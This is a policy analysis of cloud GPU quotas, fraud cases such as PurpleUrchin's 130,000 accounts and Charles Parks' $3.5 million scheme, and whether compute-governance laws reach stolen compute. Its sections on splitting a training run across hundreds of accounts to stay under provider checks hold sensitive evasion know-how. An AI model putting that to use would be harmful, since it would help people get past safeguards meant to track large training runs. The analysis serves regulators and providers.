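Opening a cloud account under a false name is easy, but getting GPUs with it is much harder. The large providers give new customers few GPUs or none, and they review requests for more. One group of fraudsters got past these controls by creating more than 130,000 accounts and taking a little ordinary computing from each. Another fraudster, a man with two companies and an invented business plan, obtained $3.5 million worth of computing, including GPUs. Both amounts are far below what a frontier training run needs, but the second method would be much easier to scale up.

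### What a new customer can rent

To open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure, a customer gives contact details and usually a way to pay. This isn't enough to rent many GPUs, because the provider also sets a GPU quota, which limits how many GPUs each account can use at once.

When a customer opens an account, AWS sets default quotas for each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). Customers cannot start a machine that would put them over the quota. According to a guide by TU Delft, a Dutch university, the starting quota for one family of GPU machines was zero. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*, quotas apply to each subscription separately, so a customer with several subscriptions has to request an increase for each one. The edition for Microsoft's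 Chinese service lists a default GPU quota of zero.

Google Cloud limits how many GPUs of each model a customer can use in each region and how many GPUs they can use worldwide, so a customer may have to raise both limits. *Quota 'GPUS_ALL_REGIONS' exceeded. Limit*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a worldwide limit that was zero and stayed at zero after the user upgraded from the free trial to a paid account.

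The rules for free accounts are even stricter. In *Can't create instances with GPUs, Am I doing something wrong*, a forum user replying to hydrodog quoted Google's trial terms, which bar customers from adding GPUs or requesting a larger quota. A Microsoft moderator similarly told Aldulaimi (2023), in *Using GPU compute resources in a student account*, that free and student subscriptions aren't eligible for quota increases.

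A paying AWS customer who wants more GPUs has to submit a separate request for each region and describe what they want to do. TU Delft found that AWS usually handles such requests in less than a working day, which leaves little time to investigate. But TU Delft's example concerns a family of machines with relatively modest GPUs, and AWS may examine requests for powerful ones more closely.

Google's quotas may also rise as a customer uses the service more, which makes an established account more valuable to a thief than a new one. In the Mandiant case, the intruder applied for extra GPUs from inside a victim's cloud account, so the request appeared to come from a customer the provider already knew.

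The newest chips are harder to get through an ordinary request. Google lists no standard quota for the H200 or its successors, the B200, GB200 and GB300, only quotas for customers who commit to a period of use and for "preemptible" machines, which Google can take back when it needs them. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025) directs customers who want to reserve those machines on demand to their account manager, so they have to deal with a person.

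AWS also rents out reserved clusters, called Capacity Blocks, for short projects. It places the machines in a block close together and connects them with very fast networking, which large training runs need. The Chinese edition of the same guide gives a limit of 64 machines in one block and 256 across several, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per machine. New accounts start well below this limit. AWS Fundamentals, an independent website, lists the default for one type of H200 machine as zero blocks, though customers can ask AWS to raise it.

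An approved quota doesn't guarantee any chips. Microsoft describes a quota as "a credit limit on Azure resources, not a capacity guarantee", and Google warns that a region may have run out of them.

### Credit control as compute governance

A GPU quota works like a credit limit. A cloud provider that bills customers after they have used its machines is lending to them, so every new customer is a credit risk. Microsoft says it sets quotas to prevent budget overruns due to fraud and to stay within Azure's capacity. Google says its quotas, for example, protect other users from unforeseen jumps in usage. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, puts Azure's on-demand price for a single H100 at about $6.98 an hour, so an account with eight H100s runs up a bill of about $1,340 a day.

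The limits still work as unofficial compute governance, because anyone who wants to train a model under a false identity has to get past them. But providers set these limits for commercial reasons and can relax them for the same reasons. If GPUs became plentiful, providers would no longer need to ration them. They would then weigh fraud losses against the sales they lose by turning customers away, and neither figure includes the harm a model might do to other people.

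A cloud provider mainly needs to know whether a customer will pay, while a regulator would want to know who the customer is and what they are building. A thief who never pays is a problem for both, but a sanctioned company that hides its identity and pays on time is commercially a good customer for the provider.

Smaller GPU clouds may be easier to rent from. Thunder Compute, which competes with Azure, says in its marketing that specialised providers can be three to five times cheaper than Azure for smaller jobs, with "no quota overhead". This doesn't show what checks such companies make, but it suggests that they think the large providers' quotas annoy customers enough to make them switch.

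Even without a formal quota, a small company can rent out only the GPUs it has, and it would probably notice a new customer who took half of them. Marketplaces, where GPU owners rent their machines to strangers through a website, have a further weakness because the owner may rely entirely on the marketplace's check, knowing nothing else about the customer.

### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

Some fraudsters get around small allowances by opening a very large number of accounts. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a group in South Africa that did this to mine cryptocurrency. The group mostly used free and trial offers, a practice known as freejacking, and Unit 42 traced its activity to August 2019.

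Unit 42 counted more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku, a platform for running web applications. At the group's peak in November 2022, its software opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

The group's software got past GitHub's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Payment checks also failed in some cases. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid balances and concluded that the group had registered them with stolen or fake credit cards, used as much computing as it could and abandoned them when the bill came.

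The small allowance on each account worked better. One of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190, although it suspects that other accounts owed much more. TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* reports Sysdig's estimate that each of the group's free GitHub accounts cost GitHub $15 a month, which would rent an H100 on Azure for about two hours. At that rate, all 130,000 accounts would have cost nearly $2 million a month if they had been active at once, but most were on a different platform and many were probably short-lived.

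The group was also collecting the wrong hardware for AI. Unit 42 describes the group as trying to use as much CPU time as possible and doesn't mention GPUs. Even 130,000 accounts would give someone no GPUs to train a model on if each account started with a GPU quota of zero.

The case also suggests that public counts of fraudulent accounts can be much too low. When Sysdig exposed the campaign, it reported more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on another platform, Buddy. Unit 42, which had collected over 250 gigabytes of the group's own data, later reported a total more than forty times as high. Investigators seldom have such data.

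### How Charles Parks got GPUs

Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, opened far fewer accounts but got far more from each. Between January and August 2021, he defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York). Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

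Parks registered the accounts under various names, email addresses and company affiliations. Some of the email addresses belonged to companies he operated, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He falsely told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at the same time.

The providers believed enough of this to give him higher levels of service. They also let him defer payment, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). Prosecutors presented the deferred billing as fact when he pleaded guilty, according to the office's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*.

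Press accounts of the indictment add details that prosecutors alleged but never had to prove at trial. Reddick, in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, reports that Parks set up five accounts at one provider. Twice he was using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the previous one for non-payment and fraud. DCD, a data centre trade publication, puts the losses at $2.5 million for a Seattle company and more than $969,000 for a Redmond company, and infers that these were AWS and Microsoft.

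SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* reports that the elevated services included GPUs. *Alleged cryptojacking scheme consumed $3.5M of stolen computing to make just $1M* (2024), an Ars Technica article preserved by Creative Collaboration, quotes the indictment as saying that Parks launched "tens of thousands" of GPU machines at the Seattle provider. He can't have run them all at once for long, because even 20,000 machines at $1 an hour each would have used up $2.5 million in about five days.

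At the $3 to $4 an hour used earlier for an A100, the $3.5 million fraud could have supplied roughly 875,000 to 1.17 million GPU-hours for AI training, or about 31 to 42 H100-years. That is only 4% to 5% of the EU threshold, but Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet training runs compared earlier, took 38 H100-years. So on a generous estimate, one fraudster with a few accounts obtained as much compute as that project's contributors supplied willingly. The true figure was probably lower, because part of the $3.5 million was for storage and other services, and many cloud GPUs in 2021 were older than the A100.

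Parks's five accounts at the Seattle provider consumed an average of $500,000 each, more than 2,600 times PurpleUrchin's $190 debt. The difference came from the providers' employees, who approved the higher service levels and deferred bills, and accepted his answers when they asked about his unusual usage and mounting debts. The provider had therefore detected signs of trouble through its monitoring but took too long to act on them. Its suspensions also failed, because it didn't recognise Parks when he came back.

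A stricter identity check might not have stopped him at the start. MultiMillionaire LLC was a real company with a real owner, and the lies that mattered were about what he was doing and whether he would pay. His use of real companies probably made him easier to find afterwards, but police didn't arrest him until April 2024, more than two and a half years after the fraud ended. A court can still order someone to repay a debt after that long, but it would have much more trouble recovering every copy of a model trained on compute obtained by fraud.

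A front company renting GPUs for a sanctioned user would have some things in common with Parks, including a registered name and a plausible story. But it could pay its bills, which would be a large advantage, since Parks drew attention through his debts as well as his usage.

### Four hundred accounts or one contract

A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,250 H100s. A fraudster who could get eight on each account would need

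3,250 ÷ 8 ≈ 406 accounts

At PurpleUrchin's peak rate, software could open that many accounts in 80 to 135 minutes. Getting eight H100s for each account would be harder, because each would need its own approved request. A provider that received hundreds of similar requests from new customers would have good reason to compare them.

Each account would also owe about $40,000 after 30 days and $121,000 after 90 at Azure's on-demand price. The whole run would cost about $49 million, fourteen times what Parks took. Parks persuaded the providers' staff to let him pay later, but a fraudster with 406 accounts would have to do this repeatedly or replace accounts as the provider closed them.

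The number of replacement accounts the fraudster needs depends on how quickly the provider catches the existing ones. If, for illustration, the provider closed 1% of the accounts each day, the fraudster would lose about four a day and have to open 365 more over the run. At 5% a day, the fraudster would lose about 20 a day and more than 1,800 in total. Both calculations favor the fraudster because they treat the closures as independent, when traffic between the accounts could lead an investigator from one to the others.

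The 406 separate servers also wouldn't make a good cluster unless the provider happened to place them together on a fast network. Otherwise, the fraudster would have to use low-communication training. By the rule of thumb that Epoch AI applied to internet training, 406 groups need about 3.2 times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model, so matching a conventional run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,300 accounts.

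Memory also limits the fraudster. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, enough for about 40 billion parameters at the usual 16 bytes each. To use 10^25 FLOP on a model of that size, the fraudster would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens, 38 times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on. Splitting a larger model across several accounts would avoid this, but it would increase traffic and interruptions.

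A front company with a signed contract would face almost none of these problems. It would need one identity, one business plan and one successful negotiation, and the provider would supply the fast network. AWS's published limit is 2,048 GPUs across Capacity Blocks. A customer using that many H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 143 days, and newer chips would shorten that time.

The company might need less than $49 million. If specialised clouds are three to five times cheaper, and if this held for a large cluster, the bill would be about $10 million to $16 million. Few criminal groups could justify spending that much on an uncertain product, but a government could, as could a large company that export controls had barred from buying chips.

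A contract of this size would get much more scrutiny than a free trial. The provider's sales staff would probably want to see the customer's financial accounts, meet its managers and understand the project. A shell company with no employees, products or history would look odd. But a front company could have real engineers doing real AI work, and its only false statement might be about who owned it or who would receive the model. The sales staff would also want to make the sale, and an offer to pay in advance would settle the provider's main worry, which is getting paid.

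The single contract carries an extra risk, because a provider that discovered the deception could cut off the whole cluster at once. A fraudster with 406 accounts at several providers would be more likely to be discovered on any given day, but might lose access to only part of the hardware.

### What a provider can see without reading the data

Cloud providers can learn something about what a customer is doing without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues argue that the records providers already hold would probably be enough to develop one check that classifies a job by type, such as large-scale training or inference, and another that adds up the compute the job used.

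Classification would be useful against someone like Parks, whose usage didn't fit his story. A training website for 10,000 students should have busy and quiet periods, while mining keeps a GPU at full load around the clock. Classification would be much less useful against a front company that truthfully says it is training an AI model but lies about who is behind it, because hardware records can't show who that is.

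Adding up each account's compute works well for detecting a training run by a single large customer, but poorly when the run is split across many small accounts. Each of the 406 accounts would use about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP over 90 days, a third of what the European Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example took. A provider that checked each account against a threshold would see hundreds of modest projects, and would have to work out that the accounts belonged together before it could find the training run.

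Heim and colleagues deliberately aim their scheme at frontier developers, whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the burden on ordinary customers low. A $49 million contract would fall within that range, but an account with a $121,000 bill would be far below it. They also say that making classification robust against evasion is an unsolved problem. Providers currently can't learn more detailed facts, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, "confidential computing" might let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest.

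Their proposal gives providers one role that bears directly on theft. As "securers", providers protect their infrastructure and their customers' models from intruders.

Cloud companies already do some policing for governments. For example, laws on child sexual abuse material require them to detect and report it, and the United States has proposed requiring them to identify foreign customers. Extending such duties to AI training would mainly expand the policing they already do. But unlike an abusive image, which is illegal wherever it appears, a training job is illegal only because of who is running it or what they failed to declare.

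Fraudulent accounts are even harder to link when a fraudster spreads them over several providers. Parks used similar tactics at two companies during the same eight months, and PurpleUrchin's operators used several platforms. Prosecutors' announcements about Parks don't mention either provider warning the other. If the Seattle company had shared his name and company details when it first suspended him, the Redmond company might have refused him or closed his accounts sooner.

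This kind of sharing has drawbacks. Providers compete and don't want to reveal who their customers are. If they kept a common list of suspected fraudsters, an honest customer listed by mistake could lose access to every large cloud at once, perhaps without learning why. Providers could expose fewer people by sharing details only of accounts they have closed for fraud. That would have been enough to flag Parks, but it wouldn't flag a front company that nobody had caught yet.

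Providers in other countries would also have to take part, because a customer who can openly rent the same chips abroad has no need to deceive anyone. Heim and colleagues warn that without their participation, AI developers could move to places with weaker oversight. They also warn that foreign governments may not accept American companies monitoring their organisations' computing.

### The price of stricter checks

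Existing limits already delay honest customers. In *$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota*, a customer with a verified billing account describes trying to test one L4, a modest GPU. The customer's quota was zero, and the request to raise it to one was stuck over a weekend while the trial period ran down. Tim (2025), in *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, describes a week of failed requests for ten T4 and A100 GPUs on Azure. Microsoft closed some of the support tickets within minutes without giving a reason.

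Forum complaints show that the review process turns away or delays some people who say they have ordinary uses in mind. They don't show how often this happens, since people whose requests go through have little reason to post. Providers have no easy way to count the honest customers they put off either, although they can count the fraud they suffer.

Under stricter identity checks, providers could ask for passports, company ownership records and a detailed account of each project. They would then hold sensitive documents on many people, which a thief could steal and use to open more false accounts. Researchers and start-ups might have to describe unpublished work to a competitor, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models. Demanding payment in advance would deter non-payers without collecting more personal data, but it would be hardest on customers with little cash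 and would do little to stop a well-funded front company.

One compromise is to closely check only customers who want a large cluster. The cut-off then determines how many fake customers a fraudster needs. The table assumes the same 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP and Azure's on-demand price.

| Largest cluster available without close review | Accounts needed | 90-day bill for each account |
|---|---|---|
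| 8 H100s | 406 | $121,000 |
| 64 H100s | 51 | $965,000 |
| 512 H100s | 7 | up to $7.7 million |
| 2,048 H100s | 2 | up to $31 million |

A cut-off at 64 H100s would leave most students and small companies alone and still force a fraudster to maintain 51 separate identities, each with a bill of nearly $1 million, twice what Parks ran up on an average account at the Seattle provider. At 512 H100s, the fraudster would need only seven convincing identities. The lowest cut-off protects best against large training runs, but it puts anyone who wants more than one server through the full process.

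No cut-off in the table would prevent small-scale misuse, such as fine-tuning an open-weight model. Even closely checking everyone who rents a single server would not stop a person with a clean record and a few hundred dollars.

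## Were compute rules ever meant to bind thieves?

The compute rules in force in December 2026 mostly put duties on companies that develop large models and companies that supply or operate advanced chips. Someone who steals a few GPUs usually falls outside these rules, as would someone who rented the same GPUs for the same job. Theft is therefore a loophole only when it gives people compute that the rules would have denied them, or hides a training run that they would have had to declare.

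To compare the rules, suppose a hospital owns a server with eight H100s, which it uses to analyse scans. One night an intruder breaks into the server and fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. As calculated earlier, this takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP and less than four hours. Suppose also that the model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-operations rule.

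| Rule | Who has duties | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of general-purpose models | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | More than 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Broadly the same as California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
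| US chip export controls | Exporters and whoever holds the chips abroad | A restricted destination, or "knowledge" of a restricted use | In force, extended on 19 November 2026 |
| US cloud identification proposal of January 2024 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer | Apparently never finalised |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on later regulations | Foreign remote access to controlled chips | Passed by the House, not the Senate |

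### Laws for developers of large models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect them. The Commission can change the threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it as training runs grow.

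Under the Act, a provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market. An intruder who keeps the fine-tuned model for private use therefore isn't a provider, however much compute they used.

If the intruder publishes the model, it matters whether fine-tuning counts as developing a new one. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models suggest that it does when it takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The original took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 50,000 times what the intruder used and would take the hospital's server 21 years to reach.

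The guidelines set fixed thresholds for modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The hospital's server would need about four months to reach even the lower threshold. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification.

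California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning counts toward this total, but the law applies to people who use that much compute themselves, so making a small change to someone else's model doesn't appear to qualify. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes nearly every criminal. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely.

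These laws are meant to make the largest developers explain what they are building and how they manage its risks. The hospital has no duties under them because it didn't develop the model. The theft doesn't change the original developer's duties, which in this case are the EU's lighter ones for general-purpose models below the threshold.

### Export controls and rented chips

US export controls are instead meant to limit what rival countries can do with American chip technology. They require a licence to send advanced chips to China. But the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, had long advised companies that providing computing capacity as a service wasn't an export.

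Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could therefore apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, reports suggest that China could be remotely using the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%.

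The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files reports.

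Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the cut-off as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 that is about 990 × 16, so the cut-off is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is very close to the EU's threshold, probably by coincidence. A Chinese company can apparently rent up to 760 H100s from a foreign data centre without triggering the new licence requirement. Other restrictions may apply, for example if the US government has blacklisted the company or if it uses more than half of the data centre's compute. The ShadowRay 2.0 cluster, at 35 to 50 H100s, had less than a tenth of what such a company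 could rent.

The hospital is far below the cut-off. If it is in the United States, the new data-centre rule doesn't apply. If it is in Malaysia, its eight H100s are about 1% of the limit, and it neither agreed to provide compute to anyone nor knew that anyone was using it.

The rule is stricter about a data centre that changes how it uses its chips after buying them. The owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer" then needs a licence before providing the restricted access. Taken literally, those words might describe an intruder who hijacks a very large overseas data centre for a Chinese company, but an intruder is very unlikely to apply for a licence.

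The rule adds up the compute that restricted companies receive across "linked data centers", which share work as though they were one facility. This stops a company from avoiding the limit by splitting a job between two connected sites. But it works only if the operators know whose job it is, and someone using hijacked machines wouldn't tell them.

Suppliers also have to check their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should keep records of a foreign data centre's identity checks, including whether any of its customers have Chinese owners. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. These checks could expose a front company with hidden owners, but not someone using a stolen login.

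The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has legal authority for all of it, since the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The bureau maintains that some of these rental arrangements have been illegal since 2023, but Morrison Foerster calls its claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

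### A proposal that began with hackers

The US proposal of January 2024 is the only item in the table that began with a concern about hackers. It goes back to a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rented American cloud servers to attack American targets. The order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who were training highly capable AI models, and the department combined the two requirements in the 2024 proposal.

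Heim and colleagues saw this as the start of a record-keeping role for cloud providers and suggested extending it to American customers training frontier models. The AI reporting duty lost its basis when the 2023 order was revoked in January 2025. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule on either part. As of December 2026, the closest thing to a national KYC duty for compute is the ownership check that American suppliers must make on overseas data centres.

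The proposal would have done little in the hospital case. If the hospital owned its server, no cloud provider would be involved. If it rented the GPUs, the provider's customer would be an American hospital, so the provider would have no foreign customer to identify or report. The 2021 order concerned hackers who become customers rather than those who take over a customer's account.

It would have covered some account fraud, though. The 2021 order included free trials, so American providers would have had to identify PurpleUrchin's operators, who worked from South Africa. Providers would also have had to establish that Charles Parks, an American in Nebraska, wasn't foreign, but the main identification duty wouldn't have applied to him.

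### A bill that might cover an intruder

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to controlled technology, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The bureau would have to write regulations before any detailed duties applied.

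The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access "by a foreign person through a network connection" from somewhere other than where the item is. For access to count, the Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes no condition about the owner's consent. On a literal reading, it could cover a foreign intruder on a hospital's server, though probably not an American one.

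Lawmakers probably weren't thinking about hijacked computers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urges the Senate to close a "loophole" that lets foreign bad actors use advanced chips through cloud computing. The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't lawfully buy.

The House definition also includes "reckless, or negligent" access, and other parts of the bill penalise providing access. A hospital that carelessly left its server open to the internet could be accused of providing it to the intruder, though this argument seems weak because carelessness isn't the same as offering a service. Under the bill, the definition doesn't lower the standard of intent for criminal liability, but that protection doesn't mention civil penalties. The bill would be clearer if it exempted victims of theft.

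The U.S. Senate's version of the *Remote Access Security Act* is narrower. It covers access by a "foreign person of concern" through a "cloud infrastructure service". IAPS explains that this means users from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea who rent basic computing infrastructure. An intruder on a server the hospital owns would fall outside this definition whatever their nationality, because no cloud service is involved.

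IAPS recommends adding managed services that let customers train models without controlling the underlying machines. It also says the House version seems broad enough to include online software, which could give the bureau authority over access to AI models. If so, and if the owner's consent is irrelevant, the House version might also cover LLMjacking by someone abroad.

The Senate hadn't passed the Remote Access Security Act by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills, including one on chip location, to the annual defence package. The Act wasn't one of them. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors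 will have to introduce it again.

### Is theft a loophole?

Sastry and colleagues mention stolen compute in only one sentence of their long case for compute governance. That may have been enough, because theft is already a crime. Police can arrest the hospital's intruder without a compute threshold, and prosecutors convicted Parks of wire fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

However, the main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, exempts small thefts of compute from one of its offences, which is using unauthorised access to commit fraud and obtain something of value. The exemption applies if the intruder obtains only the use of the computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. At the $3 to $4 per A100-hour used earlier, the intruder's job would cost $280 to $375 to rent, so it would fall within the exemption. A thief could use eight A100s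 for six to nine days before passing $5,000.

Other offences in the same law would probably still apply, such as obtaining information from a computer without authorisation. In the EU, a 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access when the intruder breaks through a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Countries can go further, but the minimum standard may not cover a server with no password. These gaps don't make stealing compute lawful in general.

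People who think theft isn't a loophole can also point to the purpose of the rules. Export controls are meant to slow rival countries, and compute thresholds are meant to make large developers visible. Both can succeed even if a few criminals steal GPUs.

The quantities strongly support this view for now. The 670,000 H100-equivalents in IAPS's brief are more than 13,000 times the generous estimate for the ShadowRay 2.0 cluster. If the figure is roughly right, a government with limited staff would gain far more by controlling overseas rentals than by chasing hijacked clusters. A country trying to catch up in AI would also struggle to plan a national programme around machines whose owners could take them back at any time.

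The opposing view is that rules based on knowing who uses compute fail where the risk is greatest, because they depend on honest customers and attentive sellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its new rule by the harm that advanced models could do, including helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and supporting cyber-espionage and disinformation. Those harms don't depend on whether the user paid for the chips. The people most determined to cause them have the strongest reasons to avoid a contract in their own name, so the rules will tend to miss them.

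This is a serious objection, but if the hospital's intruder had rented eight H100s openly, they would still have had no obligations under the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The export rule wouldn't have required a licence for such a small job in a foreign data centre either. The fine-tuned model might be dangerous, but it escaped attention because the rules don't cover small jobs.

A company under strict US sanctions is a better example of a loophole, because it might be barred from buying or renting the chips at all. If it hijacks them, it gets compute that the rules were meant to deny it. But a few dozen hijacked GPUs for a month won't undo a policy meant to limit a country's access to hundreds of thousands.

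The clearest loophole would be a secret training run above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the thresholds above which the law treats a model as potentially dangerous. No seller, cloud provider or regulator would know who had the compute. The objection is right about the design of the rules, but such a run would require a much larger theft than anyone has documented so far.

A law can apply to a thief who ignores it, and prosecutors may later be able to add the violation to the charges. But an anonymous intruder in another country might never face a court, whichever laws they broke.

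### If capable models need less compute

Some critics doubt that compute thresholds are a good guide to risk even when everyone obeys them. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, better algorithms and extra compute at inference can all help smaller models match larger ones.

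Ansari similarly lists more efficient algorithms among the main threats to compute governance. Developers can also stay below a threshold by training a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation) or by splitting a training run so that no single party has to report it.

These criticisms make small thefts more worrying. If a dangerous capability needs 10^25 FLOP today and 10^23 in a few years, the required theft shrinks from 800 H100-years to eight. But the cost of renting the compute legally falls by the same factor. If thresholds will soon miss dangerous models, they will probably miss those trained on rented chips too, and preventing theft wouldn't solve that problem.

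Regulators could lower the thresholds, but this would bring in universities and small companies with no dangerous intentions. Erben and colleagues instead recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, with regular reviews. Their proposal makes sense if the purpose is to track the few companies at the frontier. It would also leave more models below the threshold, including some that were recently at the frontier.

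Defenders of compute thresholds usually say they are only a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Regulators can use the estimate to decide which developers to examine, then judge the models by what they can do. On this view, a threshold doesn't need to catch thieves, but regulators would then need another way to learn about them.

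### Security duties for compute owners

Existing AI laws include some security duties, but these mostly protect models. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights (the trained parameters). When Heim and colleagues describe cloud providers' security role, their examples are also stolen models, stolen data and attacks that shut down important services.

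The hospital isn't an AI developer, so its duties come from general cybersecurity and health law. The EU's NIS2 directive covers many hospitals and cloud providers and requires them to manage security risks. In the United States, the HIPAA rules require hospitals to protect electronic patient records. Following these rules well also makes a hospital's GPUs harder to hijack, but this is a side effect. Neither set of rules treats computing power itself as dangerous if misused.

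A direct duty would require anyone with a large enough cluster to control who can submit jobs, keep usage records and investigate unexplained activity. Careful owners already take these precautions, but it is hard to decide which owners the duty should cover. A thief would need about 1,000 H100s to steal 10^24 FLOP in a month. A threshold of 1,000 H100s would cover the clusters most useful for training a large model and exempt hospitals, but it would not have covered the largest cluster known to have been hijacked in the ShadowRay campaign.

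A duty that began at eight GPUs would cover the hospital, many university departments and thousands of small companies. Regulators couldn't inspect them all, and a hospital might reasonably prefer to spend its money on patients. A sensible compromise would be strict duties for the largest clusters and basic requirements for everyone else, which could be as simple as putting a password on any server open to the internet.

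Software makers could do part of this with less effort by changing open defaults like those of Ray and Ollama. One safer default could protect thousands of owners who would never read a government guideline. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many products with digital elements to be secure by default from December 2027. The Act's coverage of an open-source tool depends partly on whether a company supplies the tool commercially, and the Act won't fix systems that people have already set up badly.

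Owners could also look for jobs that don't belong on their machines. Ansari describes classifiers that used signs such as power draw and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even if intruders didn't try to disguise their work, that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If a hospital ran 200 legitimate jobs a week and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them, staff would have ten to investigate every week.

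The classifier would be even less helpful if the hospital trained its own medical models, because another training job wouldn't look unusual. Comparing jobs with a schedule might work better, because a job running at three in the morning that no employee recognises is suspicious whatever it computes. For a small owner, an automatic alert when the GPUs are busy outside normal hours may be more useful than an elaborate classifier.

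### Reporting stolen compute

Most owners who discover an intruder have no duty to tell an AI regulator. Under NIS2, the hospital must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, which is one that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. Four hours on idle GPUs might not qualify. Under HIPAA, the duty to report depends on whether the intruder compromised patient records.

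The hospital may still have to report the break-in because the same server held patient scans. The report would go to a cybersecurity, health or data protection authority, which would want to know whose records the intruder saw and might never ask what the GPUs had been computing.

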